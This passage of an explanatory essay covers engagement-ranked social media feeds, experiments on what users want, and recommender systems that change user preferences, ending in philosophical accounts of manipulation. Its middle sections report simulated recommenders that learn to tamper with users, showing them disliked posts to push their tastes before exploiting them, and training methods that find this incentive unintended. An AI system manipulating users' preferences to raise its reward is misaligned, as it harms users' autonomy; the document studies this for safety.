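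When p exceeds one third, the reflective self expects a loss and stays away, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. By the same reasoning, the user who loses 1.0 under the new ranking should never have opened the app. The example holds only if she doesn't foresee how long she will stay or has some other reason to come.

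*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones' social apps. It also cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would rather a platform did not exist but stay on it because they fear missing out.

In the model, the company wants only to make its users happy. It errs by inferring their preferences from their behaviour, so a charity running a feed without advertisements could make the same mistake. Engagement is a good guide in the model if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. A feed that maximises engagement then leaves users nearly as well off as possible.

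Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, but this is open to challenge. People often plan to read more foreign news than they will enjoy, and someone who meant to be in bed by ten may be right to finish the film.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

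Overall, users liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers vary, and 0.2 is usually considered a small difference). But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so ranking increased use of the site but users liked the tweets only slightly more.

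Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a real platform with millions of posts might do better.

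*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, found a wider gap. The news feeds participants put together for themselves were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. These participants said they wanted politically diverse views, and their feeds included opposing ones. Arranging a whole feed may lead people to think about balance in a way that judging one tweet at a time does not. They may also build the feed they think they ought to want.

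### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott and colleagues studied the question by measuring time spent instead of ratings. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks they paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Those participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that some of their earlier use had been habit.

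Other participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for help cutting their viewing time shows that viewing time does not simply reveal what people want.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% depends on an economic model, so it is less certain than the 22 minutes, which the researchers measured directly. The experiment also covered whole apps, not ways of ranking, so it can't show how many of the 48 minutes a different feed would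 save.

Overuse does not make social media bad for people on balance. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from poor self-control at about $20 billion a year across American users. Those users gain an estimated $50 billion to over $300 billion a year from a single platform. About 42% of participants also did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones.

The three economists distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would turn it down if they could choose in advance. Autoplay could be addictive for one viewer and merely engaging for another, and it would raise viewing time in both cases.

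### Feeds with other objectives

Researchers have recently begun to measure the effects of changing people's feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted some of their political opinions, but it had no significant effect on their well-being. Seven weeks may be too short for any benefit or harm to show.

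Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues assigned each of 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. An engagement feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, a second feed was chronological, and a third gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. The engagement feed had roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. However, Brady's team built its own imitation of a commercial ranking, and a large platform's version may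 be better at finding things people like.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. It tested five new rankings, which favoured content such as constructive posts, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to both Democrats and Republicans. Under the new rankings, people spent on average 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, so X's own ranking was not maximising viewing time.

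The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, which was their main purpose. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Replacing engagement with a worthier objective therefore doesn't guarantee that users get what they want.

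### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known attempt to improve its objective went wrong. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family and show them less from businesses and the media. According to CJR (2021), he cited research suggesting that material from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being.

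The new objective was a score called "meaningful social interactions". It gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account the relationship between the people involved, according to a CNN report on internal documents carried by the American broadcaster KEYT. In the original formula, a like earned one point and a substantial comment thirty. The company also had a commercial motive, because engagement had been falling, according to the documents. The new score quickly helped, according to an internal note from November 2019.

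Comments are a fair sign that friends are talking, but people also comment when they are angry. Jonah Peretti, then chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the kind of post that now did well. He cited one that had set readers arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which obtained the internal documents, noted that BuzzFeed had a stake in the matter because it depended on Facebook to spread its work.

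Facebook's own researchers, who had no such interest, reached a similar conclusion. According to passages of the Journal's report reproduced by Political Wire (2021), they found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions. They also found misinformation, toxicity and violence "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Employees warned that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. The score had altered what people posted as well as what Facebook showed, and an experiment that only rearranges existing posts would not detect the change in what people posted.

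Facebook said it made the change to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The trade group News Media Alliance reported that a Facebook spokesman, Andy Stone, said ranking was not to blame for the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Stone was right about the history, but the researchers had made the narrower complaint that Facebook was rewarding posts for provoking people, which a company can do even in a country that is already divided. However, the leaked documents are only a selection, and they don't show how much angrier the feed became.

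### Why platforms keep using engagement

Engagement predicts whether people come back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds are consistently more likely to remain active over the long run than people with chronological feeds. Returning to an app is better evidence of benefit than staying longer on each visit. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps returning has presumably judged it worthwhile. But habit weakens that inference. More than 70% of participants in the self-control experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, and few people weigh the costs and benefits at that moment.

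Asking users directly also has problems. Few people answer surveys, so platforms get far less data from surveys than from behaviour. Those who do answer may tire or give the reply that makes them look better. Many people also find it hard to describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When they instead specified their wishes through a structured manual process, the resulting feed did no better than the baseline.

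Platforms can use both kinds of evidence. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), also led by Cunningham, grew out of a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. It concluded that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, but that adding measures of quality and asking people about individual posts keeps even more of them. Pinterest has described using such signals, according to Social Media Today, and its chief executive, Bill Ready, warned that ranking by engagement alone can favour the "car crash we can't look away from". A company that wants loyal users therefore has a commercial reason to add these signals, at least until it loses more from reduced viewing time than it gains from loyalty.

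### Honest error and known error

A company that sincerely mistakes viewing time for satisfaction is still ranking by its best estimate of what serves its users. It is helping them badly, and calling this manipulation would stretch the meaning of the word.

Once a company's own evidence shows that users dislike what its formula favours, the formula is no longer the company's best estimate of what they want. If the company keeps the formula because longer visits let it sell more advertising, it is steering users, even though no seller has paid for a place in the feed.

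Facebook came close to this in 2020. Its staff had proposed removing the boost for posts that the software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook removed it for posts about politics and health. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but did not want to adopt it if it significantly reduced the company's score for "meaningful social interactions". By then the company's researchers had told managers that the score was rewarding outrage, so a drop in it was a poor reason to refuse a remedy. Zuckerberg may have believed that the score still did more good than harm, and the reported documents don't rule that out.

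A company can know that engagement differs from what users want without knowing how to correct for it. It might learn that a third of viewing time is unwanted but not which third, and Stray and colleagues' results show that a well-meant replacement for engagement can leave users slightly less happy. It is reasonable to keep using engagement while looking for a better measure.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways a platform could check whether engagement matches what its users want. It could survey people after short and long visits to see whether satisfaction falls as visits lengthen. It could suggest breaks and count how many people leave, or check whether fewer people visit as the average visit gets longer. Large platforms test small changes to their feeds all the time, so one that has never run such a check can't claim that a mismatch was impossible to find.

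## When recommendations change what users want

What a feed shows a user sometimes changes what she wants. Such a change is called a preference shift. Checking a feed against what its users want assumes that the feed doesn't cause these shifts.

Suppose a woman likes slow guitar music, and a streaming service plays her a guitarist from Mali who is new to her. She loves him. She has found music that suits the taste she already had. A year later she tires of guitars and starts listening to opera because a friend sings in one. This is an ordinary change of taste that would have happened without the service. Now suppose the service keeps playing her the same few chart hits until she likes them and rarely skips a song. Here the service changed her taste, and the change made her easier to satisfy and predict.

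The service's records would look much the same in each case, because she plays more of something she used to play little of. A change that a system causes isn't always bad, since good critics also change people's tastes. The worry is about a system that gains from the change itself.

### Why planning ahead creates a reason to change people

Suppose a system shows a user one of two items in each round and earns a point for every click. Item A gets a click with probability 0.5 each time. Item B gets a click with probability 0.3 for the first five rounds and 0.9 after that, because her tastes have changed.

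| Rounds | Expected clicks, always A | Expected clicks, always B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Over n rounds (five or more), A earns 0.5n clicks and B earns 1.5 + 0.9(n − 5), so the two are equal at n = 7.5. A system that plans seven rounds ahead shows A, and one that plans eight rounds ahead shows B. Its designers asked only for clicks, but over eight rounds the system gets the most clicks by changing what the user wants.

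Many systems have no fixed end point and instead give later clicks less weight. If a click is worth a fraction g of a click one round earlier, B wins in the long run when g⁵ is greater than one third, or when g is above about 0.80. Engineers might set g at 0.75 or 0.85 for technical reasons without realising that this choice determines whether the system will change people's tastes.

Older recommender systems mostly tried to predict the user's next choice. Designers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase its total reward over a whole sequence of actions. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) mentions YouTube and Meta among the companies leading this work. Such a system still has to discover that showing B eventually increases its total reward, and to do that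 it must show B five times while getting less reward. On a platform with millions of users, this will happen to some people by chance.

### Finding the incentive by accident

A recommender may learn to change its users even when its designers want it to optimize only for the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by improving its predictions, but also by altering users' interests or driving away users who are hard to predict.

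They tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses each round to cooperate or defect. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and ordinary learning programs almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Programs trained this way often cooperated, even though the reward had not changed. A copy that has been cooperating is still benefiting from its earlier choices when the copies are compared, so it tends to survive. Q-learning, another common method, went wrong even without competition between copies. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80%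 to 90% of the time. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperation appeared alongside high scores in its records.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news site. Showing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less. Interests therefore drifted under any recommender, but they drifted faster and further with population-based training. Predictions also became accurate sooner, and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that more accurate recommenders may carry more of this risk.

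One proposed remedy rotates programs between separate groups of users, so that no program stays with one group long enough to benefit from a change it has caused. This worked well in a simple game but failed on a news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems designed to plan ahead. They define user tampering as such a system changing a user's opinions or preferences in order to increase later engagement. To distinguish tampering from side effects, they compare the system with a hypothetical one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what people like. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the real system is exploiting its influence over the user.

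In the simulation, the software shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Each right-wing post she sees makes her more likely to click left-wing ones, up to a 75% chance.

The software learned a three-stage strategy. It first showed a left-wing user mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed her leaning. For roughly the second quarter of the sequence, it showed her mainly right-wing posts, which she rarely clicked. Then it switched to left-wing posts, which she now clicked more often than before. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. It left a centrist user's tastes alone because it had nothing to gain from changing them.

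Annoying her could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing posts at her original 40% click rate would get 12 clicks. If eight right-wing posts got only 0.8 of a click but pushed her to the 75% ceiling, the remaining 22 posts would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Tampering brought only a modest gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the software with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The alternative got about as many clicks, so a company that compared the two only by clicks would have seen little difference. Yet the software kept learning to tamper in repeated training runs.

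The researchers gave the simulation five types of user in training and built in one way of influencing them. They based this on research in which people who saw a lot of opposing views became more polarised. That effect is uncertain in real people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) notes that field experiments with content from the other party have found both more polarisation and less.

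A platform's owner could also pursue such shifts on purpose. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards meant to encourage them to shift users' beliefs, but cautioned that this did not prove that anyone does this or that current systems could.

### Forecasting the shift before release

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The company trains a model on records of what earlier systems offered and what users chose. The model infers each user's preferences at every step, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The company then runs the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers a list, the model predicts a choice and updates the user's preferences, and the cycle repeats.

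The company compares the resulting forecast with changes it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues suggest two benchmarks: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random, which they call "natural preference shifts". They measure the distance by calculating how much the user would have valued the items she chose under each benchmark. They also trained a recommender to score well on both benchmarks and on current engagement.

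| Value of the chosen items, judged by | System that considers the next choice | System that plans ahead | System that plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The system that considered only the next choice also changed people's tastes, though less, so avoiding long-term planning doesn't guarantee safety. With the penalty, the items suited people's original tastes much better. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. It was about 30% compared with the unpenalised system that planned ahead, but under 8% compared with the system that considered only the next choice.

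In the two-item example, whether the penalty stops the system from changing the user's tastes depends on its size. Suppose the system scores each item by its current click probability plus its original one. Over n rounds, A earns n points and B earns 1.2n − 3, so B takes the lead after 15 rounds instead of 7.5. A system that plans more than 15 rounds ahead therefore still scores higher by changing her tastes. To remove this advantage, the score must weight her original click probabilities at least twice as heavily as her current ones.

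All of these users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues chose settings that rewarded changing people's tastes. Simulation let them check their forecasts against the users' true preferences. A company with real users can check only whether its model predicts their choices, and different accounts of what someone wants may predict the same choices.

### Is a change that would have happened anyway safe?

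Initial preferences alone are a poor standard. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if someone becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, a system that relies on an outdated model of her will serve her badly. Carroll and colleagues also call this benchmark "very crude".

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate life without a recommender. Ideally, they would know how a person's tastes would develop if she could see everything available and take it all in. Nobody can collect data on such a person, and random items are a doubtful substitute because they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. If two thirds of the videos on a site are about celebrities, random viewing may well increase people's interest in celebrities. In the simulation, tastes also drifted under random recommendations, but in the opposite direction from under the engagement-driven systems.

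Even a perfect estimate of what would have happened anyway would show only whether the platform caused a change, not whether the change was good. If a teenager's friends are drawing him into gambling, a feed that kept pace with his growing interest would count as safe, while one that got him interested in football instead would count as a departure from the estimate. A documentary that gives a viewer good reasons to change her diet also changes her preferences, and few people would object to it.

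The benchmark is therefore better for flagging changes to investigate than for judging whether they are bad. Carroll and colleagues mostly present it that way. They list some changes they trust and suggest a company investigate large departures from them. This is a sensible precaution for a service with a billion users. Adding the benchmark to the training objective goes further, because it discourages good changes as well as bad ones before anyone has looked at them.

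Krueger and colleagues' approach doesn't need a benchmark. A system with no incentive to change people's tastes has no incentive to preserve them either, so users can still change their minds when they meet a good argument. But removing the incentive doesn't prevent accidental changes. Neither approach distinguishes changes the user welcomes from those she doesn't.

### When a predicted rating changes the real one

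Experiments with real people have tested much simpler kinds of influence. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of the film site MovieLens to re-rate some films. People were fairly consistent when they saw no prediction. When the researchers showed a false prediction one star above or below a person's original rating, new ratings tended to move towards it. Users sensed that something was wrong and were less satisfied with the system that gave false predictions.

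Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues found the same effect in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). Participants watched a television programme after seeing a rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them. Some saw 4.5 out of 5 and others 1.5, and those who saw the higher rating liked the programme more. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was. In a later experiment with jokes, it grew roughly in proportion to how much the displayed rating had been distorted.

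This influence can make a recommender look better than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the site predicts four. If seeing that prediction persuades her to give 3.5, the site's error falls from one star to half a star, although its prediction was no better. The site then uses her rating to make its next prediction.

These experiments measured what people said immediately after watching, not what they chose a month later. A viewer may also have adjusted her rating without enjoying the programme any more or less.

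In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) looked for longer-term influence in Amazon book ratings using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that estimates how much effort users must make to show a recommender that their preferences have changed. Among more than 50,000 users, the barrier rose significantly between 1998 and 2018. But Rystrøm warns that the way the study selected users limits the conclusions it can support, and the data leave out the browsing and purchases that Amazon also uses. A high barrier would mean that Amazon was slow to respond to changes in users' tastes, which doesn't show that it caused them.

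### Feeds and political opinions

Most of the large experiments on feeds have studied political opinions, which researchers can measure with surveys. Opinions aren't quite preferences, but a person's political opinions affect what she wants to read, so a feed that can change her opinions can probably change her preferences too.

In the largest of these experiments, conducted during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users either the normal feed or a chronological one for three months. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the chronological feed changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut content from like-minded sources in people's Facebook feeds by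 about a third. According to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, this did not reduce polarised attitudes as expected.

YouTube has a reputation for leading viewers towards extreme videos. Simulations make this plausible for news. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee, 2023) ran a simulation with 40,000 articles, in which readers soon received more extreme ones. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such recommendations change people's minds, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants. Participants used a site that resembled YouTube and had its real videos and recommendations. After each video, some people got a balanced choice of what to watch next, and others got mostly videos that shared the slant of the last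 one.

An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (2023), describes the first three experiments, which used videos about gun control and the minimum wage. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely moved their opinions. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the effects of months of viewing, or about the few people who may be unusually susceptible.

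Two experiments on X did find effects. In one, published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024 and used a language model to spot posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For a week, a browser extension pushed these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

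Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with at least three years of change in American attitudes, but this comparison mainly reflects how slowly the national average moves. Both results were only just statistically significant. Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect was gone by the final survey. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

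In the other experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues compared the ranked and chronological feeds over seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect.

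The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The ranked feed led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they returned to a chronological feed. The researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the group that had switched to the ranked feed than in the group that had not.

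A user who follows an activist may only have discovered somebody who shares her views, just as the woman discovered the Malian guitarist. The changed answers about Trump and Ukraine are harder to explain that way. They seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

### Why the experiments disagree

Longer exposure doesn't always have a larger effect. Seeing fewer hostile posts for a week changed how X users felt, while three months with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on Facebook users. Length probably matters more in the YouTube experiments, since 23 minutes of video is little compared with everything a person has already heard about guns.

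The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties, consistent with the Facebook results. The opinions that did change were about current news, on which people may be less settled. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility between the parties, but they targeted the posts most likely to provoke it. A chronological feed changes the whole mix of posts, and its effects may cancel out.

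The comparison feed may matter most. The Facebook experiment switched the ranking off for people who had used it for years. If the ranking had already influenced their views and the accounts they followed, three months without it might not undo that. Such an experiment measures how quickly an effect wears off, not whether it ever occurred. X's results show both patterns on one platform, but the people who had chosen the chronological feed made up only 24% of users, and were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for those differences did not change the result, though the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

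Platforms also change during an experiment. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily altered its ranking to reduce misinformation during the 2020 experiment, so the normal feed contained less of it than usual. Timing may matter even without such changes. In the model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed increases engagement in about a third of months and reduces it in the others.

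### Incentive, ability and actual effect

Simple arithmetic shows that a recommender system has an incentive to change its users if it gains from later clicks and their tastes respond in a profitable direction. In simulations, common training methods can find this incentive, sometimes even when designers have tried to rule it out. The simulations can't show how often real tastes respond in that way.

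There is good evidence that recommendations and rankings can change people's ratings and opinions, usually by small amounts. It would be much harder for a platform to use a planned series of recommendations to steer someone toward a taste that suits it, because that would require a reliable model of how the person changes. No experiment has demonstrated this kind of steering on real people.

In a 2023 experiment, X's ranked feed shifted some users' opinions. The experiment provides no evidence that the feed promoted conservative activists because users with changed opinions would click more. It may have promoted them because their posts were already popular, or because of how the company set up its ranking.

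A company could investigate this with Kasirzadeh and Evans's imaginary twin. It would train the same recommender twice on simulated users, once with tastes that respond to recommendations and once with fixed tastes, and compare the recommendations. It could also randomly assign new users different feeds and measure whether people with the ranked feed become easier to predict over the following year. The second test would be slower but more convincing, because it wouldn't depend on a simulation of how people change.

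## What counts as manipulation

An experiment can show that a feed changed someone's opinions or tastes, but whether it manipulated her also depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people usually think it is wrong. They disagree about what distinguishes it from other kinds of influence, so they can reach different verdicts on the same recommender.

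### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes rational persuasion as offering people reasons they can evaluate. Coercion limits people's options until the only sensible one is what the coercer wants. A friend who points out that hotel A is closer to the beach is persuading, while a robber with a gun is coercing. Both act openly and need the other person to understand the situation.

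Manipulation lies somewhere between persuasion and coercion. The philosopher Allen Wood places it on a continuum with coercion, as influence that affects a choice "without quite removing it", according to *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022). Defining manipulation as influence without coercion would be too broad, since that would also cover good arguments.

Deception means causing false beliefs on purpose, with or without a lie. Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, gives the example of a seller who advertises a flight for "just $199" without mentioning fees that bring the price to $299. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Other kinds need no false belief, because a seller can play on a customer's guilt or loneliness while saying only true things.

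A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or changing prices much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the idea famous in 2008, suggested that cafeterias put healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues think this nudge may well be manipulative because it relies on diners not noticing why they choose that food, though they think it is perhaps justified. They don't object to nutrition labels, which openly help people think. In their view, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in people's decision-making instead of correcting it.

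In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises and constantly updates. Cafeteria shelves normally look the same to everyone, but a cafeteria with hypernudges would rearrange them for each diner as she walked in, based on what she took yesterday and what similar diners took this morning. A ranked feed does something very similar with posts. A hypernudge could still serve the diner, for example by putting fruit in front of her at the hour when she usually buys cake and regrets it. But it is harder to notice than an ordinary nudge, since no two people see the same shelf, and it can find weaknesses that are peculiar to one person.

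### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Nearly everyone has some of these weaknesses, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first number they see. Others are personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to understand their decision.

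One of their examples is a doctor's advertisement on a health website. Giving contact details to people who are looking for a doctor manipulates nobody. But the doctor could be a psychiatrist whose advertisement appears only to people that software flags as possibly depressed, at the hours when they are likely to feel worst. The advertisement may be accurate and the treatment may help, but readers don't know that somebody chose that moment to reach them because they would find it hard to think clearly.

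This account clearly distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. It also explains how people feel afterwards. Someone who was coerced resents the threat, while someone who finds out that she was manipulated feels "played" because she has learned that she didn't understand her own reasons for acting.

### A guilt trip in plain sight

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* retells the best-known counterexample, which comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend together, he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, knowing that this will make her feel extremely guilty. She cancels the trip. This looks like a typical case of manipulation, even though Mike has hidden nothing.

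Klenk adds a case from online advertising. Zaire, a marketer who knows exactly how targeting works, hadn't planned to have children. Shortly before she turns 30, she starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She recognises the tactic and does her best to ignore it, but begins to have doubts.

Susser and colleagues reply that in most such cases someone tried to hide a strategy and failed. Once a person knows someone is trying to influence her, she can take that into account like any other fact. A defender of their view could add that if Janice can't resist the guilt, Mike has coerced her, and if she can resist it but gives in, she has merely acted on a bad reason.

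The reply doesn't fit Mike very well. He never tried to hide anything, and an unpleasant feeling is not much like a gun. Zaire's case also suggests that knowing where an influence comes from doesn't always allow people to discount it.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether an act counts as manipulation depends on how alert the victim is. A car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride would manipulate a customer who misses the tactic but not one who spots it, even though he said the same thing to both. Klenk worries that governments would then try to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can avoid most of this problem because they distinguish between trying to manipulate and succeeding. They can say the salesman behaved manipulatively towards both customers but succeeded with only one. But this distinction doesn't account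 for Mike, who wasn't trying to be covert.

### Influence that bypasses reflection

Sunstein's definition doesn't require secrecy. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015 draft, published 2016) calls influence manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein's 2025 book chapter describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The newer wording seems to put more weight on how the manipulator treats people, and Sunstein now says it covers many important cases, but not all.

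Mike's guilt trip counts as manipulation on this account because he worked on Janice's feelings when he could have shown her the crime figures. The account also allows for degrees of manipulation. In the earlier essay, subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative and a sign warning of deer is clearly not. Other cases fall in between, such as a vivid presentation about a mortgage or a website redesigned to draw customers to the most expensive products.

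Whether an influence counts as manipulation depends largely on the word "sufficiently", which Sunstein deliberately left open. Choosing a mortgage calls for more thought than choosing a song, so the same cheerful music might be manipulative in a bank's advertisement and harmless in a playlist. But "sufficiently" doesn't mean "justifiably". Police officers who bypass a kidnapper's capacity to reflect are still manipulating him, even though they have good reason to.

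The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but learns that her voters do, and that they respond to good arguments. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Jongepier and Klenk consider this manipulation because she treats the voters purely as a means to office. But she has appealed only to their capacity to reflect. The example is less convincing than the guilt trip because, if her arguments are sound and she keeps her promises, the voters have little to complain about beyond her insincerity.

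Some judgements, such as liking a food or being attracted to a person, are properly automatic. Barnhill raised the problem that changing them with vivid pictures and clever associations might be manipulation, even though they don't call for reflection. Sunstein acknowledged this problem in a footnote but didn't resolve it. It matters more for recommender systems because much of what people choose on Spotify or TikTok depends on judgements like these.

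### Trickery

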